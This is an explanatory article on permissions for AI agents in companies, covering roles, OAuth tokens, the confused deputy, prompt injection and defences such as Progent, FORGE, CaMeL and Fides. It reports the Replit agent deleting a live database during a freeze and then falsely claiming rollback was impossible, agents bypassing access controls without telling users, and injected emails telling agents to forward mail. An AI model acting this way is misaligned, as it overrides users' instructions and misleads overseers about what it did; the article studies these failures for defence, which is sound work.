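# Access control and permissions for AI agents in enterprise systems

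## How software permissions work and what AI agents change

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may use which data, and what they may do with it. It became necessary when many users began to share one machine, and most office work now depends on it, from opening a customer's record to approving a payment. Companies have recently begun connecting AI agents to their mail, databases and payment systems. An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. Engineers designed most of the existing access rules for employees and ordinary programs, and agents don't closely resemble either.

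### One request, from login to database

A clerk in an accounts department wants to know what her company owes a supplier. She signs in with a password and perhaps a code from her phone so the system can verify that she is who she claims to be, which is called authentication. From then on she is a principal, meaning a person, agent or service that the system can identify and give permissions to. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) called the principal "the unit of accountability in a computer system". If she opens the supplier's file, the log should record her name.

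When the clerk clicks on the supplier, the finance application sends the database a request to read one record on her behalf. Software at an enforcement point intercepts the request and allows or blocks it. This decision is called authorisation, and it depends on whether there is a permission, which is a rule that allows this principal to perform this operation on this resource. A permission can be narrow enough to let the clerk read the supplier's record but not change the bank account number in it. Saltzer and Schroeder pictured a wall around each protected object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard needs to know which users may enter, and each user needs a reliable way to prove who they are.

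People often confuse authentication with authorisation, and the confusion matters more with AI agents. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress that knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent is allowed to take that specific action for that specific person.

An administrator could set permissions by listing every employee against every file, but that is slow and invites mistakes. Most organisations instead use role-based access control, which David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised in 1992. *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, published by the US standards institute NIST, explains that administrators give each user one or more roles, and each role carries a set of privileges. A clerk might hold an "accounts payable" role. When she moves to sales, an administrator changes her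 role instead of editing hundreds of individual permissions. NIST cites an estimate that by 2010 most users in organisations of 500 or more people worked under such a scheme.

Attribute-based access control allows finer control than roles do. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) defined it for US federal agencies as comparing attributes of the user, the object, the operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions with a written set of rules. A rule might let clerks read invoices from their own region, during working hours, on a company laptop. NIST says attribute rules can be easy to set up but complex to manage.

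Some requests come from programs rather than people. An overnight job that matches invoices to purchase orders, for example, logs in through a service account, a principal that belongs to a program. Surapani and colleagues describe the conventional service account as running a stable program against predefined resources. An administrator can therefore look at what the program does and work out in advance which permissions it needs.

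A credential is a secret or signed token that a system accepts as proof of a program's identity or authority. The simplest kind is a static key, a string that works for anyone who holds it, so the receiving system cannot tell the intended program from a thief. For a long time, people also gave programs their own passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that now underlies much delegated access on the web, lists problems with this practice: the program stored the password, gained far more access than it needed, and kept that access until the owner changed the password, which also cut off every other program that used it.

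OAuth gives an application a token instead of the user's password. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. The printing service sends her to an authorisation server that the photo site trusts, where she signs in and approves the request. The printing service receives proof of her approval, exchanges it for an access token, and presents the token to the photo site, which checks it and sends the photos. The printing service never receives her password. The token has an expiry time and a scope, which is the set of operations and resources it is valid for.

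Scopes are also limited in what they can express. Surapani and colleagues point to scopes such as `email.send`, which lets a token's holder send email but doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the task that requires the email. This matters little for a printing service that does one thing, but a good deal for a program that might send any email.

### Two principles and an old failure

Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles, two of which appear in nearly everything written about agents. One is least privilege, which means giving a principal only the permissions its task needs. They argued that narrow permissions limit the damage from an accident or error and leave fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a privilege.

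Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and it requires a dependable way to identify the source of every request. Any system that saves time by remembering the results of earlier checks therefore needs scrutiny. If it remembers that a clerk could open a file on Monday, and she loses that access when she changes jobs on Tuesday, the remembered answer is wrong until someone updates it.

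The same paper includes the question of whether there is any way a user named O'Hara could access file X. Checking the file's permissions is not enough, because O'Hara might be able to change those permissions, or change who may change them, and so on up the chain. Everything a principal can do, directly or through a chain of other permissions and credentials, is now called its effective permissions.

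Saltzer and Schroeder presented their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. A system can check every access and still go wrong. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output from a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write in that directory and let it overwrite the billing file.

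Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and could not keep them apart. The term "confused deputy" now means any program with broad authority that can be induced by someone with less authority to use that authority for them. Tymshare's engineers first added a command that let the compiler specify which authority it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The customer would then have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

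AI agents can have nearly the same problem. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks a company's agent to show all employee salaries. The user has no access to the human resources database, but the agent does, for administrative work. If the agent runs the query with its own permissions, the user gets the salaries, because the database checks the agent's access instead of the user's.

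### What an agent is made of

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The model does the reasoning. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and environment. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or an expense system. The environment is where the agent runs, and it determines which files, websites and systems the agent can reach. An agent that is fairly harmless on a personal phone can therefore be a serious risk on a laptop inside a company network.

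These parts work in a loop. The harness gives the model descriptions of the available tools. The model produces a structured request to use one, the harness or another program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses its next step. In Anthropic's example, an employee asks Claude to file the receipts from a business trip. Claude reads each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, and submits the expense. The expense system then flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. Before trying again, Claude may ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive, which nobody had listed as something the task would need.

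The harness in this example might also contain a rule that Claude should never submit an expense without the user's confirmation. If the rule is a sentence in the model's instructions, it is a written policy that only the model's own compliance enforces. If it is code that holds back every submission until the user clicks a button, it works whatever the model decides, at least for submissions that pass through that code. A harness does not automatically provide this stronger enforcement. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, warns that a harness does not by itself isolate an agent from the rest of the machine; isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it.

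Most connections between agents and company systems now use a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created and later gave to the Linux Foundation. Before MCP, every new data source needed its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Now a company can put an MCP server in front of a database, and any AI application that follows the standard can connect to it as a client, list the server's tools and call them. For example, the Model Context Protocol site suggests connecting a company chatbot to several databases so that staff can analyse the data by typing questions.

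The standard has spread fast. In July 2026 Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Downloads are a loose measure of use, but connecting an agent has become easy. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts over 950 servers in the company's directory and describes a feature that lets an administrator authorise a connector once, after which employees inherit access through their existing groups. This convenience makes access harder to control. Surapani and colleagues observe that an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain email or payment tools, which extends its reach without anyone deploying new code.

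The Model Context Protocol (MCP) includes authorisation that builds on OAuth. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the research, describes MCP's scopes as coarse-grained. The old confused deputy problem can also occur in MCP. The protocol's *Security Considerations* names it as a risk for MCP servers that stand between an agent and another company's systems.

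Tools also bring in text from strangers. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that steers it to actions its user did not ask for. For example, an email in the user's inbox might tell the agent to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. A vulnerable model may comply, because instructions and data reach it in the same stream of text. Surapani and colleagues class this as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the email's sender gets the agent to use the user's authority.

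### Neither employee nor program

An agent can exceed its task even when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI's guide compares three ways of processing an invoice. An employee checks the invoice against the purchase order, notices anything odd and decides whether to pay or ask. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent reads the invoice and related correspondence and works out what to do. Suppose invoice processing depends on a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and refers the decision to someone else. The conventional program stops. The agent may infer that renewal serves its task and try to pay. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, every permission allows the payment, even though nobody authorised the company to sign a new contract.

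Zhou and Zhang trace the difference to how each system is built. In conventional software, developers specify in code which components call which others, and they keep that logic separate from untrusted data. An agent works out its actions while it runs, from language that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant preparing a report from approved records can process them locally or send them to a hosted service. Both options produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another organisation, and permission to read a document does not include permission to share it. The user may not have known that both options existed.

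This makes least privilege hard to apply, because the principle assumes that someone can determine what a job requires before it starts. An administrator can do that for the overnight invoice job. With an agent, the user or organisation has to issue a grant while the plan is still incomplete. A grant is the authority delegated to the agent for one task, together with its conditions. A narrow grant may leave the agent stuck halfway or asking for more, but broadening it enlarges the blast radius, which is the harm the agent could still cause after all enforced limits are applied.

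Companies have always given employees more access than any single task requires, because employees' needs are unpredictable too. But employees use judgement with that extra access and work at human speed, so colleagues have some time to notice a mistake. An agent works at software speed, and the invoice example casts doubt on its judgement about where a task ends. According to OpenAI's guide, the person or organisation that deployed the agent remains responsible for it.

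There are four main views on how to limit what agents can do. The first is to enforce rules outside the model, typically with a policy engine, a separate program that decides by fixed rules whether to allow a request. The second is to give each agent its own identity and only the authority its task requires. The third is to have a second model review each action, and the fourth is to require human approval for consequential actions. A company can combine these approaches, but their supporters disagree about which to rely on most. They differ on four questions: whether anyone knows what an agent can reach, whether people can write the intended limits down precisely, whether technical boundaries hold against capable agents and attackers, and what people can still oversee.

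## The case for enforcing limits outside the model

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a company's live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The user, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from requests in plain English. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when nothing on the live system should have changed.

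According to SaaStr's own account, this happened even though Lemkin's instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. The app had a single database for both testing and live customer data, which nobody at SaaStr had realised, and the agent had direct access to it. Replit also had no way to enforce a freeze, so the freeze was only a written policy.

Afterwards the agent generated an apology and an explanation that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. It also wrongly reported that Lemkin couldn't roll back the database, and he recovered the data himself. Because the same model produced both statements, its explanation deserves no more trust than its claim about the rollback.

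Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", and one of the company's first remedies was to take away the agent's access. According to Replit's current documentation, each app has a development database that the agent can edit and a separate production database that it can't. The agent reads live data from a read-only copy. When the owner publishes the app, the agent's changes to the structure of the development tables are applied to the live database, but Replit flags any that could remove data and requires the owner's approval. In a database that Replit manages, an agent that ignores warnings can therefore no longer delete customer records on its own.

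Supporters of outside enforcement conclude from cases like this that software the model can't override has to enforce any limit that matters, and that instructions to the model shouldn't count as limits on their own.

### Strict rules and polite requests

In *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), IBM researcher Baracaldo places every rule for an AI system on two scales. One runs from fuzzy to strict and describes how precisely the rule is defined. The other runs from soft to hard and describes how it is enforced. Hard enforcement is deterministic, so the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer. Soft enforcement relies on a language model or another statistical model, which may do the right thing nearly every time but isn't guaranteed to.

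Several combinations of rule and enforcement are fine. A list of forbidden words is a strict rule, and a few lines of code can enforce it. "Prevent hateful speech" is fuzzy, so a company trains a classifier to catch what it can. Researchers still disagree about what counts as sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its user, and soft methods are the best available defense. The mistake is to rely on asking the model to follow a strict rule when hard enforcement already exists. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, and the Replit deletion is her main example. "Don't change the production database" is a very strict rule, and database software could enforce it long before AI agents existed.

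She attributes the habit to convenience. Any rule that fits in a sentence can go into a prompt, and the model will seem to follow it, perhaps for weeks.

An agent can fail even without an attacker. Baracaldo cites experiments by Jha, Triedman and colleagues in which agents ran into harmless simulated errors, such as a missing file. In 64.7% of those runs, the agents then did something dangerous, such as probing systems without authorisation or getting around access controls. In more than half of these failures, they never told the user.

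Attackers add to the risk, though models have become much harder to fool. AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, gives agents 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging, and plants hostile instructions in the data they read. *Trident* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack with no other defence in place, but that attacks from a newer benchmark worked on all four models tested. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a larger exercise by the company Gray Swan, in which all 13 frontier models complied with some of the 272,000 attempted injections, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at the lowest rate, about five in a thousand malicious emails would succeed, and an attacker can send a thousand emails for almost nothing.

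A check outside the model avoids most of this uncertainty. Its designers can assume the agent might attempt anything, and they don't need to know whether a bad request came from a trick, a misunderstanding or a malfunction. They can also test the check with sample requests before deployment and rely on it to give the same answers later. Baracaldo still wants companies to train models to follow rules and doesn't object to putting the rules in the prompt as guidance, but she counts the model as a single layer of defence, however well trained it is.

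### From request to verdict

Security engineers usually split enforcement outside the model into three parts, including an enforcement point and a decision point. Suppose an accounts agent reads an email and generates a request to change a supplier's bank account number. The enforcement point, which sits between the agent and the finance system, intercepts the request before it takes effect. It then sends the decision point a description of the request, including the principal acting, the tool being called and the values passed to it.

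The decision point is the policy engine. It fetches the relevant rules from a policy store, compares the request with them and returns a verdict. If the rules let agents read supplier records but not change payment details, the verdict is a denial, and the enforcement point blocks the call and returns an error to the agent. After a favourable verdict it would have released the call to the finance system. Some verdicts also carry an obligation, such as notifying a manager, which the enforcement point has to fulfil. (Baracaldo's name for the store is "policy information point", which other writers use for a service that supplies facts such as a user's role.)

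This split lets an administrator tighten a rule in the store without touching the agent or the finance system. Linux works in a similar way. The developers of its kernel, the core of the operating system, chose where the code checks for permission before a sensitive operation, but left others to decide what to allow. At each of these fixed places, called hooks, the code stops and calls whichever security module the administrator has installed.

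Access rules do little good unless every route to the data is checked, an old principle called complete mediation. Suppose a check controls an accounts agent's access to bank details in a database, but the agent can also run commands on a machine where the database password is stored in a configuration file. The agent could use that password to reach the bank details without going through the check. Sandboxes and network limits exist largely to close such routes.

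### Rules for single calls and for sequences

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a policy engine for tool calls. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the values the agent passes to it. For example, a rule might allow a Slack message only if the recipient is `alice`. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and the engine blocks any call that matches no rule.

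In Progent's running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs more permissions. A language model proposes the wider policy. A solver, a program that settles logical questions mechanically, then determines whether the new policy allows any call the old one didn't. If it does, somebody has to approve the change. If the new policy only narrows the old one, Progent applies it automatically.

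One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent follows it and calls the email tool, but no rule allows that call, so Progent blocks it and returns an error. The agent then posts the summary. The hidden instruction might also fool the model that writes the policies. That model would then propose a rule allowing outside email, the solver would classify the change as an expansion, and the person who reviews expansions could reject it.

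Progent cut the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In that test, every policy expansion was approved automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies, the share of successful attacks fell to zero, and only 6% of the policy updates needed approval.

Progent did somewhat worse in an outside test. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reran it on the same benchmark and recorded at least 20 successes in 629 attacks, or a little over 3%. The setups differed, so the gap may not mean much. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a more basic limit. Progent checks only tool calls, so it misses attacks that only change what the agent writes to its user. It also misses attacks that stay within the permissions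 for the task. Shi and colleagues accept both points. Their example of the second kind is a seller who tricks an agent into favouring one product among several legitimate options.

Rules about single calls have another weakness. The same email to the same outside address can be harmless or disastrous depending on what the agent read beforehand. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a system called FORGE to deal with this. It records every message, tool call and result in a graph and links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. People write the rules in Datalog, a logic language that programmers first developed for querying databases. The main example takes one line:

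```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

This rule blocks an action only if it sends something outside the company, may have been influenced by untrusted content, and may carry sensitive data. Supporting rules pass the untrusted and sensitive labels along the links in the graph, so anything that depends on an untrusted event also becomes untrusted, however many steps later.

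Suppose a purchasing agent has to read a vendor's proposal and email a summary back to the vendor. It could go about this in two ways:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| First call | Reads the vendor's proposal (untrusted) | Reads the vendor's proposal (untrusted) |
| Second call | Reads the company's public price list | Reads a confidential contract (sensitive) |
| Third call | Emails the vendor | Emails the vendor |
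| Labels on the email | Untrusted | Untrusted and sensitive |
| Verdict | Allowed | Blocked |

The last call is the same in both runs, so a rule about the email tool alone would have to allow both or block both. FORGE would block the second email even if it contained no text from the contract. It has no access to the model's internals, so it treats everything in the conversation as a possible influence on what the model writes next. This is safe, but it also blocks some legitimate emails.

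The rule also has a gap. An agent that reads the contract but never opens the proposal can email the contract to anyone, because nothing untrusted has influenced it. The rule is designed to stop injected instructions, and ordinary mistakes are left to some other rule. Removing the condition about untrusted influence would close the gap, but it would also block every legitimate message that draws on sensitive data.

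Palumbo and colleagues tested the rule in a small experiment with GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model. When only a prompt told the agent not to leak anything, it sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it sent them in none of the trials and still completed the harmless version of the task every time. On AgentDojo, adding FORGE to an agent with a simple prompt-based defence reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. But task completion without an attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%, which would be a serious drawback for a company.

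The guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every action that matters and the facts it receives are true. If someone has mislabelled the contract as public, FORGE will apply the rule correctly and still let the email through.

### Permissions over resources

A tool's name identifies the kind of operation but not what it will affect. The same delete function can remove an old reminder or tomorrow's board meeting. Sharma and Grossman (2026) object in *AC4A* that a user who wants an agent to add one calendar event has to give it the whole calendar interface, including the power to read and change everything else. They define permissions over resources instead.

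In AC4A, a permission pairs a set of resources with an action. For example, a calendar's developer arranges its contents as a tree of years, months and days, and the user can grant an agent permission to create events in October 2026. Creating and writing are separate actions, so the agent could add a meeting but not move or delete existing ones.

When the agent makes a call, the application determines which permissions it requires. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and blocks the call if any remain. For example, if an agent with write access only to October tried to move a meeting from 31 October to 2 November, AC4A would block the call because the agent lacks the required permission for November.

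Progent can restrict the dates that an agent passes to a calendar tool. But someone has to write that restriction for every tool that uses the calendar, and it doesn't constrain an agent that opens the calendar in a web browser. AC4A applies the same permission to both routes and can limit which parts of a web page the agent sees. The application's developer must instead map every function and page element to the right resources. Zhou and Zhang list the accuracy of this application model as the method's main dependency.

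Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that their system has limits. An agent with write access to October may still delete the wrong October meeting. Permissions can also leak a little information. If an event this week carries the note "weekly", an agent with no access to next week's calendar can still infer something about what is on it.

### Following the data after the agent has read it

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go. FORGE does this with labels, which it adds to an existing agent from outside. Two systems from 2025, Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's Fides, go further and change how the agent works.

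CaMeL divides the work between two models, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describe. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in a client's latest email. A privileged model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the address and send the report. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. An interpreter runs the program, tags the address as coming from an untrusted email, and checks the policy before the report is sent.

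A hidden instruction in the email can't add a step, because the privileged model finishes writing the program before anything opens the email. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, which is why CaMeL needs the tags as well as the two models. For example, a company's policy might allow the report to go only to addresses in its client directory.

CaMeL's protection appears to be very strong, but accounts differ widely on how much it reduces an agent's usefulness. In *SecureClaw*'s rerun on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (about 30%), while Progent completed 59. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest.

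Part of the disagreement may come from how people configure the system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) ran CaMeL with its policy checks off and on. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one of the models. With them on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the number of completed tasks fell sharply. The two-model design alone therefore does not stop most attacks of that kind, and a task score measured with the checks off is a poor guide to how the protected system performs.

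CaMeL also assumes that the privileged model never reads untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows how this assumption can fail when several agents work together. One agent passes on a message containing an injected instruction, and the next agent's privileged model reads the message as part of its request.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, which is designed to keep more of the agent's flexibility. Every piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and the confidentiality label can record who may read it. When the agent combines data, the labels combine too. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. A policy engine checks the labels before each tool call. One basic rule allows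 a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the choice to take it. Another allows the agent to send a message only if every recipient may read its contents.

The first rule would stop most of an ordinary agent's work, because reading one email from a stranger makes the whole conversation untrusted. Fides avoids this by hiding untrusted data from the main model. If a user wants the latest three emails copied into a Slack message, the model can pass them along under a variable name without seeing the text. When the next step depends on the contents, a quarantined model can answer a narrow question, such as whether any of the emails asks for a meeting. An attacker can fit little of an instruction into a yes-or-no answer.

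The researchers ran AgentDojo using GPT-4o, with and without the policy checks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
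| Fides, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent with no checks, and none against either agent with the checks on. The average task completion rate over the four settings fell from about 84% for the ordinary agent without checks to about 50% for Fides with them. These results used GPT-4o, an older model that often mixed up the variables. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model from the same period, Fides with its checks rose from 41% to 68% on the travel tasks, so the drop would probably be smaller with current models.

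Better models won't recover everything, though. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which Fides blocks by design. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that the few attacks that remained in tests of four systems were largely of the same types, including payments dictated by a document. If a user has told the agent to pay whatever the bill says, the labels can't show whether the bill is genuine or forged.

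Companies that don't want to track labels can get some of the same protection by limiting what they connect to an agent. In October 2025, Meta proposed a simple design rule for this, the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If it needs all three, a person should supervise it, or the company should have some other reliable way to check what it does.

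An agent that reads customers' emails and looks up their accounts could draft replies under this rule but not send them by itself. FORGE's one-line rule is much the same, except that it applies when the agent tries to combine the three, while Meta's applies when someone sets the agent up. Meta's version is cruder but far easier to adopt. It also defends against little besides prompt injection. The rule would have allowed Replit's agent, which had sensitive data and the power to change it, because by every account no stranger's text was involved.

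### Rules that nobody can make strict

The main objection to enforcing limits outside the model is that much of what companies want from an agent doesn't fit into fixed rules. A policy engine can check a payee against a list and an amount against a ceiling, but not whether a payment is sensible, whether a reply to a customer is fair, or whether renewing a subscription commits the company to something nobody agreed to. If most of the mistakes agents make are of this kind, hard enforcement will prevent only a minority of them.

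Baracaldo accepts much of this. She recommends soft enforcement for rules that are fuzzy by nature, because there is nothing better, but argues that this doesn't justify enforcing strict rules softly. A company's inability to define sycophancy doesn't affect whether an agent should hold a password to the production database. She also notes that many aims have a strict part and a fuzzy part, which a company can enforce differently. To protect private information, for example, it can use a fixed pattern to remove anything formatted like a US social security number, and a looser statistical method for the rest. Between strict and soft enforcement, she sees a growing group of tools that break a complicated instruction into small steps, check the model's work on each one and repeat the steps that fail.

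The reply is convincing for cases like Replit's. For harder cases, it depends on how much of a fuzzy aim people can turn into strict rules, and some evidence suggests they can do this more fully than one might expect. Palumbo and colleagues translated an airline's customer-service policy from a benchmark into Datalog. The policy has hundreds of lines of ordinary English about cancellations, refunds and baggage. One of the resulting rules stops the agent from booking bags the customer never asked for. Although the agents always had the written policy in their prompts, adding FORGE's checks raised the share of tasks they completed correctly from 74.7% to 81.5%. On similar retail tasks, the gain was only about one percentage point.

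The same approach might work for the subscription renewal. A rule that blocks any payment without a matching purchase order is easy to write, while one that recognises a new commitment would be very hard. The purchase-order rule would have stopped the renewal, along with some legitimate payments whose paperwork was late.

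## The case for giving each agent its own identity and task-limited authority

A purchase-order rule applies equally to every payment, whoever submits it. Supporters of separate agent identities want the payment system to also check which agent is making the request, whom it is working for, and what task that person gave it. This information is often unavailable because the agent has logged in as the employee who started it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, describes people giving agents their personal and work credentials as already common.

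### Borrowing the user's login

The practice is popular with good reason, because nobody has to create an account, design a role or wait for another department. Within minutes, a coding agent on a developer's laptop can open the same files and run the same commands as the developer. A commenter from Atsign, which makes identity software for agents, wrote under the post that each of these habits was the fastest way to get an agent working "on a Friday afternoon".

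Borrowing the user's login also has a security benefit, because the agent can't reach anything its user can't. The company agent that showed a user everyone's salaries could do so only because it had its own broad access. The same query would have failed on the user's login. An agent with its own account and broad permanent permissions can therefore be more dangerous than one that borrows its user's login.

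Employees collect access as they change jobs, and administrators don't always remove it. An accounts clerk may still be able to open payroll files from her last position. She has no reason to open them, so the access goes unused for years. An agent with her permissions might open them because they turned up in a search for a supplier's address. NIST warns that an agent may also find forgotten credentials and use them to gain further access.

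Borrowed logins also make the records unreliable. If the log shows that the clerk changed a supplier's bank account number, nobody can tell whether she or her agent did it. She could be blamed for the agent's mistake, or she could commit fraud and say the agent did it. NIST singles out payments and health records, where organisations need to prove who did what in a way that the person can't later deny. And if security staff want to cut off the agent quickly, they have to lock out the clerk as well.

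Giving an agent a separate account fixes the records, but the agent may still have more access than it needs. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the job seems to involve only reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it grants more access than it intended and moves on. Microsoft sells identity-management software and has a commercial interest in this kind of warning, but the story is believable whatever products the team uses.

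The full proposal therefore combines a separate identity with a grant for one task, and the grant never exceeds what the user could do. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, calculates the agent's maximum authority as an intersection:

```
maximum = (what the task allows)
        ∩ (what the user may do)
        ∩ (what the agent may do)
```

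The owner of a database or file store can then reduce this further. For an agent that pays invoices on the clerk's behalf, the three arrangements compare as follows:

| | What the agent can do | Who appears in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's login | Anything the clerk can do, including opening old payroll files | The clerk |
| Agent's own permanent account | Anything the agent needs for any of its users, even if this clerk may not do it | The agent |
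| Agent's own identity, with a grant for one task | Only what the clerk, the agent and the task all allow | The agent, acting for the clerk |

### From a task to a payment

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay the invoices her manager approved this morning. OpenAI's guide describes how a company could limit the agent's access to what that request requires.

First, the company's identity system identifies which running copy of the agent is involved. OpenAI calls this copy the runtime. The system can do this with SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs so they can prove what they are without a stored password.

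The clerk's request then creates a task, and the company's authorisation server issues a task token. This token is specific to the clerk and to that runtime, and it records the purpose and limits of the job. The agent doesn't pay anything with it. When an invoice is ready, the harness presents the task token to the server and asks for a second credential that works only for the payment. OAuth Token Exchange, an internet standard since 2020, defines this swap. Simplified, and with the time in readable form, the new token might contain:

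```
{
  "sub": "clerk-114",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "pay_invoice",
    "invoice": "INV-2291",
    "max_amount": "480 EUR"
  }],
  "exp": "14:10"
}
```

The first line identifies the person the agent is working for, and `act` identifies the agent. The `aud` (audience) field means only the payment system should accept the token. The next part follows an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which can limit a token to one particular payment, whereas an ordinary scope such as `payments.create` would cover any payment.

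The server signs the token, so nobody can alter it without invalidating the signature. Before moving any money, the payment system checks the signature, audience and expiry time, and compares the agent's request with the details in the token. Microsoft recommends that every system repeat such checks on every call. A system that relies on checks made elsewhere can let unauthorized requests through.

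In Silverlock's design, each credential expires by the time its task ends. An agent can renew its credential during a long job, but only within the original limits.

A thief who copied the token could still use it until then. An extension called DPoP closes most of this gap. The harness signs a fresh proof for every request with a private key that the model never receives, and the payment system rejects the token without that proof. Silverlock points out that the proof covers the web address and the type of request but not the contents, such as the amount. The harness therefore has to finalize the whole request before the permission check and then send exactly that version.

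People still have to decide what permissions each task needs. Silverlock suggests that they write a template for each kind of task, such as allowing a reconciliation job to read three named tables and post to one channel. Every run uses the template, so a company needs only one policy for each kind of task, however often it runs. Its managers can later adjust a template if the logs show that no run has used a permission, or that a refusal keeps interrupting legitimate work. Silverlock advises against automatically granting whatever agents keep requesting, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine.

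### The renewal that nobody approved

If the invoice agent in OpenAI's earlier example uses the clerk's login, or a token that covers any payment, its attempt to renew the document-signing subscription will succeed.

The token above doesn't cover this payment, so the harness has to request a new one. The authorisation server refuses because the request has no approved invoice number, and the agent has to pause and ask for a new grant. OpenAI wants a separate approval at this point because signing a contract has legal consequences, while the agent carries on paying routine invoices.

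This protection comes mostly from how the company described the task. If the grant had allowed payments of up to €500 to any listed vendor, it would have permitted the renewal, and every signature and expiry time would have been valid. Unlike a general purchase-order rule, a grant can differ from job to job. On the same day, the company could let another agent, assigned to manage software subscriptions, renew the same contract.

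### Keeping secrets away from the model

Even a short-lived credential is at risk if the model can read it. Anything in the model's input may end up in a log, a summary, or a message that a prompt injection caused the agent to send. A credential broker avoids this by holding the credentials so that the model never receives them. For example, the model produces a request to pay invoice INV-2291, and the broker adds the credential and forwards the request.

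Zhou and Zhang describe a strict version called SUDP. The user approves a standardised description of one operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials checks the approval and carries out that operation, so a hijacked agent can't substitute a different operation. MiniScope is looser and relays the agent's requests throughout a session but, like SUDP, doesn't give the agent reusable credentials.

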